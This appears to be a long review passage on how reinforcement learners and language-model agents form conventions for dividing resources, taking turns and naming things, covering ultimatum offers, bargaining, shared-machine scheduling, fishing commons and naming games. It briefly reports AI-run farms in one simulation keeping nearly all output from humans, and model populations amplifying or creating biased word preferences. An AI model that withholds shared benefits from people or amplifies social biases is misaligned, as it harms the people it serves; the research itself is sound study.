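Two agents that want a reward they can't split, such as the same charging point, can still share it equally by taking turns. Neither gains by going out of turn if that only causes a collision. In experiments by Hawkins and Goldstone, some pairs of people learned to alternate almost perfectly. Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *The Coordination Gap*, tested whether Q-learners would do the same in larger groups.

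In their game, *n* agents race to a honey jar two steps away, and in each round every agent either moves or waits. An agent that arrives alone gets a reward of 100. If several agents arrive together, each gets a small fixed share, but if all *n* arrive together, nobody gets anything. The race then starts again. Under perfect alternation, each agent wins exactly once in any *n* consecutive races.

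A common fairness measure divides the lowest total reward by the highest. If agent A wins the first 500 races and agent B wins the next 500, the score is a perfect 1, even though they never alternated. The ratio can also leave out agents that have earned nothing, so it may not fall when an agent is shut out.

Papadopoulos and colleagues instead score every run of *n* consecutive races and average the results. Suppose *f* different agents reach the jar during a run, with τ arrivals in total, and *Y* agents arrive in a given race. Their main measure for the run is

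(*f*/τ)² × Σ(*n* − *Y*) / [*n*(*n* − 1)],

where the sum is over the *n* races. Perfect alternation scores 1. With two agents, a permanent winner gives a score of 0.25 and constant ties give 0. The example with two blocks of 500 wins scores just over 0.25.

Agents that move or wait at random also alternate some of the time, so they serve as the baseline. Papadopoulos and colleagues calculated that two such agents should score 0.481, and simulations gave 0.486. The Q-learners in the table could see every agent's position and who had won the last race.

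| Agents | Q-learners | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.322 | 0.486 |
| 3 | 0.142 | 0.359 |
| 5 | 0.062 | 0.243 |
| 8 | 0.047 | 0.147 |
| 10 | 0.048 | 0.111 |

The learners did worse than random agents in every group size. Ten learners scored about as well as a group in which two agents take turns and the other eight never win, while ten random agents scored as well as one in which three take turns. This failure did not show up in the usual measures, such as the reward ratio, which was 0.96 for groups of five learners in one version of the game.

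Scores rose early in training, when agents explored a great deal and their random behaviour spread the wins around. Scores then fell as exploration declined and no turn-taking convention replaced the random behaviour. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that an agent has to give up a win now for one that may come *n* races later, while all the others are changing their behaviour. They also tried a deep Q-network, which replaces the table of values with a neural network, in a group of three agents that saw only positions. It scored 0.126, against 0.134 for ordinary Q-learning and 0.359 for chance.

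They say that even agents that see only positions could represent a perfect rotation. This seems wrong, because every race starts from the same positions, so once such agents stop learning and exploring, each race must end the same way. Agents that know the last winner could rotate by a simple rule, such as B after A and C after B, so their failure to take turns is more informative. The smallest groups had little training (1,000 races for two agents, compared with 385,281 for ten), although pilot runs of other lengths gave similar trends. Since no group established turn-taking, the experiment can't show how long such a convention would last.

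### Learners that want different conventions

Köster, McKee and colleagues had earlier studied agents that, as in the contract game, all gain from agreeing on a convention but prefer different ones (*Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, 2020). Twenty-four agents, each with its own neural network, gathered berries of five colours. Berries ripen faster when more plants share their colour, so everyone gains if the agents replant the whole field in one colour. But an agent earns 2 for a berry of its favourite colour and only 1 for any other, and different groups of agents have different favourites.

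In one long run, 11 agents preferred red and the other 13 were split into three smaller groups that preferred other colours. At first each group planted its own colour, but the blue group later switched to red, and then the yellow group did too. Red became the main colour although most agents preferred another. In other runs, a minority of eight could prevail over a majority of 16 if its members preferred their colour strongly enough. When four groups were equal in size, making one colour brighter on the screen determined which colour spread.

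The agents never settled completely on one colour. Even when they all had the same favourite, the main colour stopped spreading at about 58% of the plants. Beyond that point, an agent earned more by harvesting than by replanting, so it left the planting to others.

The starting point mattered even more than the agents' preferences. When the whole field started out yellow, the agents left it yellow, even in a population where every agent preferred red. All of them would have benefited from a change, but an agent that replanted a few berries on its own would have lost, so the convention persisted.

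In longer runs, Köster and colleagues saw populations occasionally move from one convention to another. No other experiment with reinforcement learners described here reports such changes. The changes are not a reliable measure of waiting time, however, because the agents were still learning to undo less of one another's planting, and some changes may have occurred because the population had not yet settled.

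The agents were also slow to adapt to new groups. In one version, each episode drew its 24 players from 12 networks, so the most popular colour varied between episodes. The agents could have learned to switch to whichever colour suited the current group, but they didn't.

Agents trained separately may not reach a shared convention. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, considered developers who train their agents separately and then let them interact. In one of their games, two agents get (4, 1) if both choose the first option, (2, 2) if both choose the second, and nothing if they differ. The first option has the higher total and the second is more equal. Both have a Nash product of 4, so that criterion doesn't favour either. One developer could reasonably train an agent to maximise the total, and another to favour equality.

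Such a disagreement also lowered scores in a more complex game, where agents collect coins on a grid. Stastny and colleagues scored pairs of agents from 0, for a complete breakdown, to 1, for the best result under either standard. Two agents trained to maximise the total reward scored 0.82, but pairing one of them with an agent trained to avoid inequality gave a score of 0.12. Some agents treated behaviour that followed the other's fairness standard as cheating and punished it.

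Two companies' agents could fail to coordinate even if the companies used the same code and had the same view of fairness. Stastny and colleagues also trained agents with LOLA, a learning method in which each agent allows for how its opponent will learn. They gave these agents no standard of fairness. In the simple game, separate training runs settled on different conventions, and agents from different runs then failed to coordinate.

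One remedy is to give an agent several acceptable standards and let it switch when its opponent follows a different one. In the coin game, two such agents scored 0.91. But a flexible agent that meets a stubborn one adopts the stubborn agent's standard. Each developer therefore has some reason to make its own agent stubborn, and if both do, their agents may fail to agree.

*Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) cites evidence that training negotiators to maximise reward made their deals lopsided. It argues for building constraints into the negotiating system itself, so that they apply regardless of what the training rewarded.

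### A proof for simpler learners

Experiments can only show what happens within the time they run. Chasparis (2017), in *Stochastic Stability of Perturbed Learning Automata in Positive-Utility Games*, proved what happens in the long run for a simpler kind of reinforcement learner. This agent stores a probability for each action instead of a value. If it plays an action that had probability *p* and earns *u*, the new probability is

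*p* + η*u*(1 − *p*),

where η is a small constant, and the probabilities of its other actions shrink in proportion. For example, if *p* is 0.5 and η*u* is 0.1, the probability rises to 0.55. Occasionally the agent trembles, meaning that it picks an action at random.

All payoffs must be positive, so playing any action, even a poor one, makes an agent more likely to play it again. Without trembles, a group of these agents is certain to end up repeating one combination of actions forever. Depending on the history of play, that combination could be a bad one, and it need not be an equilibrium.

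When trembles are rare, the group spends nearly all its time in states where each agent repeats a single action. If η is also very small, the stochastically stable states are those with the lowest total resistance, as in Young's method, but resistance is defined differently. When one agent changes its action, the resistance of that step is 1/(η*u*), where *u* is what the agent earns after the change, regardless of what it earned before. Chasparis also proves that in coordination games, where one agent's best reply never harms another agent, every stochastically stable state is an equilibrium.

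This result has limited use for predicting bargaining outcomes, because every exact split is an equilibrium. Suppose just two agents choose among the earlier contracts, worth (5, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 5). Each gets 0.1 if their choices don't match, since the theorem doesn't allow payoffs of zero. An agent that leaves any of these contracts gets 0.1, so the first step away always has the same resistance. For each contract, the easiest next step from some mismatch also leads to that contract, so all three have the same total resistance. The equal contract was stable under adaptive play with uniform errors, but here the resistance calculation gives it no advantage over the other two.

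The proof doesn't carry over directly to deep networks. It assumes a fixed table of payoffs and a separate probability for each action. In a deep network, the same weights determine what an agent does in many situations, so a reward in one can change its behaviour in others. In the berry game, the situation also changes with every move. The theorem applies to a constant tremble rate close to zero, whereas the agents in the honey-jar game explored less and less as they trained.

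Ordinary Q-learning is also hard to analyse. When Chasparis was writing, proofs that fully independent Q-learners converge to an equilibrium covered only certain two-player games in which the players' interests were either completely opposed or identical. They did not cover bargaining, in which the players' interests are partly opposed and partly shared.

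## Language models that divide money and shared resources

A language model may favour some divisions before it has learned anything from other agents, because it was trained on text about fairness, bargaining and game theory, and later training made it more helpful and polite. A Q-learner starts with arbitrary numbers in its table, so it learns how to divide things from its rewards.

### Offers before any history

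Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, had six models play the ultimatum game for amounts from $10 to $10,000. As proposers, the models played for themselves or advised a person, and the responder was a person or another AI. In a separate task, the models named the smallest share a responder should accept. They answered each question 50 times, with no memory of earlier answers. The table gives averages over all conditions.

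| Model | Average offer | Average minimum accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 (32B version) | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

On average, every model offered more as a proposer than the minimum it would accept as a responder. A proposer could keep more by lowering its offer to the responder's minimum, so these offers and minimums are not yet a convention.

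The averages combine conditions in which offers differed widely. When DeepSeek played for itself against another AI, its offer fell from about 54% of $10 to about 6% of $10,000. Against a person, it offered about half at every stake. Llama 3.3 offered roughly 92% of $10 to another AI when it played for itself, but about 20% when it advised a person. GPT-5 mini's offers hardly changed with the amount at stake.

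The models most often justified generous offers as a way to avoid rejection. One Mistral answer advised keeping $1 and giving away $9. A dislike of inequality can't explain offers above half, since a 50–50 split would be more equal and leave the proposer with more. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that the models are this generous because they were trained to be helpful assistants.

*Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) tested ten models as proposers, with stakes from 20 to 200,000 rupees. The instructions, reused from an experiment in northeast India, point out that the smallest offer pays best if the responder cares only about money. People who had read those instructions offered 19% of the stake on average. GPT-5.1 offered 45%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 37%, Claude Opus 4.1 20%, DeepSeek-R1 4% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 2%. Only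 Gemini 1.5 Pro offered a steadily smaller share as the stakes rose.

Polachek and colleagues also had the models divide money with someone who couldn't refuse. A proposer that gives only to avoid rejection should give less here than in the ultimatum game. Five models did, including GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1. The other five, including Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, gave more, so avoiding rejection can't fully explain their ultimatum offers.

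Teo (2026) proposes in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* that language models reproduce the textbook solution in familiar games because they have seen it in training. GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-R1 come close to that solution in the ultimatum game, but most of the other models don't. Personas can bring models closer to human averages. In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025), agents with profiles drawn from survey data offered 41% on average in a single round and often rejected low offers.

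Small changes in presentation can affect offers as much as the choice of model does. Bin Tareaf (2026) tested twelve open-weight models in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, and their average offers ranged from 20% to 60% of the total. For two of the models, presenting the same information in a different format moved the average offer by nearly half the total.

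Bin Tareaf also gave responders fixed offers of 10 to 50 points out of 100, first under the usual rules and then in a version where refusing earned them 40 points. In that version, a responder should refuse anything below 40 to maximize its points. Only a small version of DeepSeek R1, the one model trained for reasoning, did so reliably. Qwen3-8B accepted even 10 points, and Gemma 2 rejected nearly every offer under the usual rules, where refusing earned nothing. People in the earlier experiments nearly always chose a best reply, but several of these models follow a rule that isn't a best reply.

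### Bargaining over several turns

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people with two language models and with Bayesian agents, programs that inferred what other players valued from the trades those players accepted and refused. Three players, who valued most colours differently, each started with ten chips of every colour and took turns proposing swaps.

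With three colours, groups of people achieved 59% of the largest possible joint gain, and groups of GPT-4o agents achieved 62%. Across the versions of the game, the Bayesian agents achieved 74–80% and Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved 42–45%.

People and GPT-4o got similar results in different ways. People tended to offer one chip for each chip they wanted. The language models often offered more chips than they asked for, sometimes five for one, and other copies usually accepted. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they offered, and the other agents often refused.

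Each group contained only one kind of agent, so no tougher bargainer took advantage of GPT-4o's concessions. In Young's model, the side that is easier to move ends up with the smaller share, and a habit of conceding could also reduce an agent's share in a mixed market. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) also found models relying on habits in supply-chain bargaining. The models' median wholesale price was 40 for both types of buyer, although the equilibrium strategy sets a different price for each.

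### Coding agents that share one machine

Agents can also develop their own rules for sharing. In *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026), five coding agents each had to rebuild a program from its executable file and documentation. They needed to run code to make progress, but only one agent could use the shared machine at a time. Each had 1,000 credits and, in the basic version, 25 minutes per task, for up to four tasks in a row. The agents bid for time slots, exchanged private messages and then voted on the order and length of the slots.

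The instructions made bids the main criterion but left the agents to settle everything else. Kumar and colleagues used language models to classify the arguments in each negotiation round. The table lists four of the 21 kinds of behaviour in the classification, with the percentage of first-task rounds in which agents used each one.

| Model | Shortest job first | Earliest deadline first | Returning favours | Forming coalitions |
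|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 44 | 3 | 19 | 14 |
| Kimi K3 | 32 | 30 | 13 | 10 |
| GLM-5.3 | 26 | 18 | 18 | 27 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 14 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29 | 19 | 0 | 0 |

All of these models used familiar scheduling rules, but only the newer and larger ones built lasting relationships. One agent suggested breaking ties by putting the lowest task number first, and another later cited this as the established rule. Some pairs agreed to alternate, and some agents kept a promise even when breaking it would have given them an earlier slot. These agents could propose a rotation in words, while the Q-learners racing to the honey jar, which never established turn-taking, could only move or wait.

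GLM-5.3 agents that remembered earlier rounds returned favours in 18% of rounds and formed coalitions in 27%, but agents without that memory did neither. Some coalitions excluded other agents, and bidding wars later replaced some agreements.

An initial advantage didn't always last either. In one test with GLM-5.3, an agent with 500 extra credits won the first slot in 45% of rounds while it had more than two-thirds of its budget, and in 11% once it had less than a third left. Overall it won 34% of rounds, compared with an average of 20% for five equal agents. With some other models, the richer agent kept its advantage for longer.

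None of the 21 categories is an equal division of machine time. Kumar and colleagues haven't established whether these rules helped the agents finish their tasks. It's hard to say whether a rule was self-enforcing, as a convention has to be, without knowing what each agent would have gained by ignoring it.

### Fishing under scarcity and plenty

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues studied groups of agents that fished from a shared stock. In each round, agents chose how hard to fish, could give up some of their own payoff to punish one another, saw how some of the others had done, and voted on a rule for the group. A run ended when the stock collapsed, when an agent starved, or after 50 rounds. The stock's growth rate was 0.2 in the scarce condition and 0.6 in the plentiful one. Agents started with altruistic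 norms (such as preserving the lake for future generations), selfish norms, or a mixture.

When fish were scarce, groups of Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o lasted longer if they started out altruistic. Groups of smaller models collapsed early whatever their starting norms. When fish were plentiful, some altruistic groups of smaller models caught too little and starved. DeepSeek-R1 groups often reached the 50-round limit, while GPT-4o and Sonnet 4 groups typically lasted about 30 rounds.

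The groups also proposed different rules. DeepSeek-R1 soon adjusted its target for fishing effort and cautiously raised it after round 40, but GPT-4o barely changed its target. In the plentiful condition, the choice of model accounted for 28% of the variation in survival time and the starting norms given in the prompt for only 2%, so the models' training affected survival more than the prompted norms did.

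Groups that could neither vote nor learn from others lasted 16 rounds on average, compared with 21 across all versions of the experiment. But voting sometimes worked better without learning from others, particularly in selfish groups, which lasted 38 rounds with voting alone. Gupta and colleagues suggest that agents who see one another's results may copy short-term winners.

The group rule was meant to set the same harvest limit for every agent, so the experiment concerns how much a group takes in total. It can't show whether agents would choose equal shares if they could set different limits for different members.

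### What a leaning towards equal splits changes

Suppose a model does lean towards equal splits. Whether this changes the long-run prediction depends on what the leaning does to the agent's choices.

The simplest possibility is that it makes some errors more common by a fixed factor. In the earlier example, leaving convention A took three errors, leaving B took two, and the population spent about 99% of its time at A when the error rate was 1%. Suppose A is an unequal split and B an equal one.

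If the leaning makes each error towards equality five times as likely, three such errors together become 5³ = 125 times as likely. At a basic error rate of 1%, the unequal convention's share of the time then falls to 44%, so the population is more often at the equal split. With the same factor of five, the share rises to 89% at an error rate of 0.1% and goes back to 99% at 0.01%. The unequal convention remains stochastically stable because the resistances are still three and two.

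Making one kind of error more common by a fixed factor can matter even as errors become rare, if moves in both directions need the same number of errors. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) models sharing farms, which give humans part of their output and refuse to trade with selfish farms, and selfish farms, which keep everything. A single mutant of either type can, with luck, take over the population. With ten farms and half of output shared, the long-run odds of sharing are (1/2)⁹ to 1, which gives the sharing type a share of about 0.2%. If mutations towards sharing were 100 times as common as mutations away from it, that share would be 16%. With 100 farms, the odds are (1/2)⁹⁹ to 1, and the same difference in mutation rates would have no visible effect.

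Chassang expects the opposite bias, because there are more ways to weaken a principle than to rediscover it. In simulations with 100 farms run by GPT-6 Luna, only about 6% of output went to humans by the end, whichever of the three sets of principles the farms started with. This agrees with the prediction that sharing would decline, but the simulations were far from the limit of rare errors, since each farm had a 25% chance in every round of having one of its principles rewritten.

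For language models, the way errors are made rare also matters. The factor of five stays fixed if errors come from a separate source, such as a program that occasionally replaces the model's choice. If they come from the model's own sampling, the factor changes with the temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's choices are. Suppose that at temperature 1 an error towards equality is 5% as likely as the model's top choice, and an error away from equality is 1% as likely. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces these figures to 0.25% and 0.01%, so the factor grows from 5 to 25, and at temperature 0.25 it reaches 625.

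This reverses the prediction in the example. Three errors towards equality are now more likely than two errors away from it at every temperature, and the gap widens as the temperature falls, so the equal convention is stochastically stable. The designer can reduce errors by lowering the temperature or by intervening less often, and these two methods lead to opposite long-run predictions for the same leaning.

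A bias that rules out some errors can also reverse the prediction. In the earlier example with samples of 100 and 200 and possible shares of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the 40–60 split in favour of the side with the larger sample was stable, with a total of 37 errors against 51 for 50–50. If no agent ever asks for more than half by mistake, the side with the larger sample can no longer move the population away from 50–50 by demanding too much. The other side must instead ask for too little, which takes 167 errors rather than 20. The total for 40–60 rises to 184 while the total for 50–50 stays at 51, so the equal split becomes stable.

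A model's preferences might instead include equality itself, which would change its best replies. In the example with cautious sellers, buyers ended up with two-thirds of the pie. Suppose each buyer's payoff now falls by a quarter of the amount by which its share exceeds the seller's. Above an equal split, any further increase in its share is then worth only half as much to the buyer, so it concedes more easily. The product to maximise becomes (*x* + 1/2)√(1 − *x*), up to a constant factor, and its maximum is at *x* = 1/2. This mild dislike of being ahead therefore reduces the buyers' share from two-thirds of the pie to half.

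Fear of rejection differs from a dislike of inequality because it is a belief about what the other side will do, which experience can correct. In adaptive play, agents form their expectations only from the record of past play, so such a belief would affect their first choices and then fade.

Agents' first choices can still decide the outcome of a real run. In the game with demands of 30, 50 and 70, each agent might remember ten encounters. If opening demands are random, about 21% of agents will remember so many demands for 70 that 50 is no longer their best reply. If agents instead open with 50 nine times out of ten and otherwise choose equally between 30 and 70, this happens to about one agent in 16,000. That population would almost certainly start at 50–50, and could stay there for the whole run even if the theory predicted an unequal split.

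Agents' initial habits can also work against equality. If most sellers are models that start by asking for 30, buyers learn to ask for 70, and the sellers' best reply is then to keep asking for 30. The population could stay at 70–30 for a very long time, although 50–50 is stochastically stable in that game. An agent that initially prefers equal splits may also stop choosing them after seeing what others do. In Chen's experiment on group favouritism, GPT-6 Astra almost always divided points equally until it received a history in which others divided them unequally.

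### An experiment that is still missing

No published experiment appears to have had a population of language models repeatedly play the Nash demand game or the contract game. The ultimatum studies mostly record single choices, and the coding and fishing agents had no fixed payoff table from which to calculate resistances.

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) studies a game similar to the demand game. Two models repeatedly make simultaneous claims on ten hats, ten books and ten balls. If their claims on an item total more than ten, the game scales them down in proportion, whereas the demand game would give both models nothing. A model can never lose by claiming everything, so the game lacks the risk that makes a 50–50 or 70–30 convention self-enforcing.

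An experiment with the real demand game would also need to distinguish rare errors from errors that never happen, which is hard to do by repeated sampling. Five of Bin Tareaf's models made the same average offer in each of six runs of 50 games. Even 300 identical offers would show only that other offers probably occur less than about 1% of the time.

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) uses a more precise method in a naming game, reading the probability of each possible word directly from the model's output. In the demand game, the same method could measure the probability that a model asks for 70 after ten demands for 50, even if it is one in a million. It could also test the logit rule, which *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (2026) uses to approximate interacting language models. Researchers could then calculate the resistance of each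 convention for that model and compare the prediction with a long run of the game.

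## Language models that settle on a shared name

Several research groups have run the naming game with populations of language models. The agents have nothing to divide, but the results show how a population reaches its first convention and how much the outcome depends on chance, the model and the starting point.

Flint Ashery and colleagues used populations of 24 agents, all copies of one model. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. If the letters matched, both gained 100 points, and otherwise both lost 50. The prompt showed each agent its last five interactions and described a 100-round game with a single partner. It didn't mention a population, so no agent had a reason to look for a letter that all 24 would accept. The letters appeared in a new random order every time, so agents couldn't agree by taking the first one.

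Populations of all four models tested (Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) settled on a shared letter. All except Llama 2 did so by round 15, with each agent getting a turn or two per round. Llama 3 populations of up to 200 agents also converged, as did populations that could choose any of the 26 letters. Larger populations took about as many rounds as smaller ones.

### A preference that no agent starts with

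All the letters were equally good, but populations settled on some much more often than others. Sometimes the agents' own preferences explain this. When Llama 3 agents could use the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly began with A, and their populations settled on A. But populations also favoured certain letters when their members had no clear preference at the start. The table shows the results when agents could choose only Q or M.

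| Model | First choices that were M | Runs that settled on M, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 |

None of the first-choice figures differs significantly from 50%. Claude's 26 runs out of 40 are weak evidence of a group preference, because 40 tosses of a fair coin come out at least that uneven about 8% of the time. The Llama 3 result is much stronger evidence, because its agents settled on M in every run even though they chose it slightly less often than Q at first.

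The preference appears once agents have earlier turns to remember. On their second turn, Llama 3.1 agents almost always repeated their letter if they had just matched their partner and switched to their partner's letter if they had not. Neither letter had a clear advantage at that point, but by the third turn, agents chose M 56% of the time.

Flint Ashery and colleagues list the eight most likely memories at that point. In four of them, both earlier partners had used the same letter, and the agent chose that letter, which is the best reply, about 99% of the time or more. In the other four, one partner had used Q and the other M, so both letters are equally good replies and the result depends on how the model breaks the tie.

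| First turn (own letter, partner's letter) | Second turn (own letter, partner's letter) | Chance of choosing M next |
|---|---|---|
| Q, M | M, Q | 55% |
| M, Q | Q, M | 85% |
| Q, Q | Q, M | 94% |
| M, M | M, Q | 16% |

The first two rows differ only in that Q and M are swapped, and so do the last two. If the model treated the letters alike, the chances in each pair would add up to 100%, but they add up to 140% and 110%. Llama 3.1 therefore tends to break ties in favour of M. Agents then meet M more often, which leads more of them to choose it.

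Stochastic stability couldn't have predicted this from the payoffs. Matching on Q gives the same payoff as matching on M, so under uniform or logit errors the two conventions are equally hard to leave, and both are stochastically stable. The agents settle on M because of how the model responds to its memory.

### From one agent's probabilities to a whole population

Querying a language model at every turn is too slow for simulating thousands of agents, so *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, by largely the same team, replaces the model with a table of its choice probabilities.

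Suppose there are two possible words. Each interaction that an agent remembers can then take four forms, because the agent and its partner each used one word or the other. An agent that remembers up to five interactions is therefore in one of 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 states. For each state, the researchers gave the model the corresponding prompt and read its raw scores, *w*₁ and *w*₂, for the two words. The probability of the first word is

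e^(*w*₁/*T*) / [e^(*w*₁/*T*) + e^(*w*₂/*T*)],

where *T* is the temperature, which they set to 0.5. A simulated agent looks up the probability for its current state, draws a word and adds the interaction to its memory.

The researchers checked this method against 1,000 answers from Microsoft's Phi-4 model in each of 64 memory states. The answers differed significantly from the table in four states at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about three such differences. Simulated populations also gave results close to those of real ones.

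They then simulated Phi-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and QwQ-32B, a model from the Qwen family, on eleven pairs of words that were likely to reveal bias. With 24 agents, interaction changed the agents' initial leanings in three ways, which the researchers illustrate with Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o:

- **Amplified:** Agents leaned towards "Mexican" over "American", and populations favoured it more strongly.
- **Created:** Agents had no preference between "White" and "African", but populations favoured "African".
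- **Reversed:** Agents leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but populations favoured "gay".

The word a population settled on also depended on the model. Agents of all four models started with nearly the same preference between "her" and "his", but QwQ-32B and Phi-4 populations settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 populations settled on "his". Testing a single agent would not have revealed this difference.

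### Chance in small populations, the starting point in large ones

The favoured word wins more often as the population grows. At four increasing population sizes, GPT-4o populations settled on "African" in 62.6%, 72.0%, 98.1% and 100% of the runs that reached agreement. The result became certain with only two agents for Llama 3.1 with "short" and "tall", but QwQ-32B needed about 10,000 with "Black" and "White". Size can also change the direction of the bias. Llama 3.1's bias reversed from "straight" to "gay" only with six or more agents.

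In a small population, a few early matches can put one word into most agents' memories, and the population then agrees on it within a few rounds. In a large one, no single match affects many agents, so lucky runs of either word largely cancel out. What remains is the average effect of the model's choices, which the group-size study describes with a mean-field equation, one that treats the population as infinitely large:

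d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ*P*ₖ(*i*, *j*).

Here *x*ₖ is the fraction of agents whose memory is in state *k*, and *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the probability that an agent in state *i* moves to state *k* after meeting an agent in state *j*. The double sum counts the agents that end an interaction in state *k*, and −*x*ₖ subtracts those that began it there.

For a simpler example, suppose each agent remembers only its last partner's word and always repeats it. If a fraction *x* of agents remember M, a fraction *x* of partners say M, so the equation gives d*x*/d*t* = −*x* + *x* = 0. An infinite population would never move towards either word, and only chance could bring a finite one to agreement. Now suppose agents that remember Q say M 2% of the time. The equation becomes d*x*/d*t* = 0.02(1 − *x*), which is positive until everyone remembers M, so M always wins in a large population.

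For real models, the researchers looked for states that stay constant under the equation and tested whether a population would return to each one after a small disturbance. With GPT-4o and Phi-4, a population that agreed on either word would return to that agreement, for all eleven word pairs. With Llama 3.1, this held for both words in only two pairs. In large Llama 3.1 populations, two other pairs ("old" and "young", "less" and "more") often produced a lasting mixture instead of agreement.

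When both words pass, the winner depends on the population's starting state. The set of starting states that lead to a given convention is called its basin of attraction. Every simulation begins with empty memories, and from there GPT-4o populations settle on "African". But a large GPT-4o population whose members already remembered only "White" would stay with "White". History therefore still matters in large populations, through their starting state rather than chance in the first few meetings.

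Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, gives a formula for the change from chance to bias. In this model, a listener moves its own probabilities a fraction α of the way towards each word it hears, and every speaker leans slightly towards one word. If the lean is *h* and there are *N* agents, the favoured word wins with a probability of about

1 / (1 + e^(−*Nh*/α)).

Suppose α is 0.2 and *h* is 0.01, which turns an even choice into one of 50.25% to 49.75%. The favoured word then wins about 60% of the time with eight agents, 77% with 24 and 99% with 100. Even 10,000 first choices wouldn't reliably reveal such a small lean, so agents could pass a test for individual bias and still produce a nearly certain winner. (This can't explain Llama 3's 40 wins for M, since its first choices leaned slightly towards Q.)

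Tanaka also ran the game with GPT-4o agents that received no rewards and chose between "Dog" and "Cat". The winning name varied from run to run with eight agents, but "Cat" won consistently with 800.

### The first convention and the long-run one

These percentages measure which convention a population reaches first. The simulations in the group-size study stop when the population agrees, or after 1,000 rounds if it doesn't. Stochastic stability concerns what happens afterwards, when errors occasionally cause a population to switch from one established convention to another.

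The convention that most populations settle on first can differ from the one they hold in the long run. In the earlier example of conventions A and B, a population leaves A about once in a million periods and B about once in ten thousand. If 90% of populations settle on B first, a researcher who stopped each run at that point would report B as the usual outcome. After another 10,000 periods, only about a third of the populations would be at B, and after 100,000 about 1%.

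In the mean-field analysis, a convention is stable if the population returns to it after a small disturbance. Both GPT-4o conventions can be stable in this sense, but usually only one convention is stochastically stable.

Flint Ashery and colleagues tested whether established conventions last by starting populations with every agent already using the same letter. Three of the four models kept whichever letter they started with. Llama 3.1 kept M but switched from Q to M, without the committed minority that overturned conventions in other tests. The population left Q almost at once, so this was not the kind of rare transition that the theory describes. Q was never a lasting convention for Llama 3.1, although repeating it was every agent's best reply.

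The table of probabilities could also help predict the long run. The formula gives every word a probability above zero, so a population would eventually leave any convention. Suppose an agent remembers five matches on M, and the model's score for M is 10 points higher than its score for Q. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of choosing Q is e^(−20), or about two in a billion. For each convention, researchers could add up these score gaps along the route to the other convention with the smallest total, just as resistance under logit errors is a sum of lost payoffs. The convention with the higher total is harder to leave, so it would be the stochastically stable one as the temperature approaches zero.

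No study described here makes this calculation. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* runs simulations of up to 100,000 rounds with the same tables, but it does so to test whether agents on a network reach agreement at all.

### Agreement from the first meeting

Agents can also agree without learning anything from one another. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) gave 14 models the rules of the naming game. Most identified it as a coordination game in which repeating a successful choice was best, and many predicted that the players would converge. Barrie and Törnberg argue that the populations may therefore be reproducing results from their training data. They also object that the simulation's code narrowed agents' options to the last name that matched, which makes later matches more likely.

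In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), the original researchers report asking the models whether they were facing one player or a population. The models always answered one player. Knowing that such games converge also would not tell a model which letter will win. Llama 3.1 abandoned Q, which a model that had only memorised the advice to repeat a success would not have done. Simulated agents in the group-size study do not have their options narrowed. They can choose either word at every turn, and their populations still nearly always agree.

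These replies make it unlikely that the models were following a memorised script, but copies of one model could still share a preference for a particular name. Bin Tareaf tested this in August 2026 in the benchmark that also covered ultimatum offers. Ten of the twelve models formed a convention in most runs. Six did so after 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the benchmark could detect one. Detailed records survive for five of those six. In all five, the agents chose the first name in the list in each of the first 20 interactions. If they had picked at random from the ten names, only about one interaction in ten would have matched.

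Agents in the first interaction have no history, so they can't have learned the name from each other. They are copies of one model with the same prompt, so if the model strongly favours one name, nearly all of them will give it. A preference that the agents share before they interact is called a shared prior.

All the agents had seen the names in the same order, so their prior could have favoured the first position or the name itself. Bin Tareaf then gave each agent its own random order. The same five models now took 75 to 129 interactions to settle, but chose the same names as before, so they were favouring the name and not just its position. The delay suggests that agents now had to adjust to each other, though only briefly. The benchmark records a convention when 95% of the last 50 interactions match, so a population that qualified after 75 interactions had been matching almost every time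 since its first 25, when each agent had taken about two turns.

Qwen2.5-7B depended much more on the order of the list. With shuffled names, it converged in only two of three runs and took 14 to 24 times as long. The one model trained for reasoning took no longer with shuffled names, but it settled on E instead of A.

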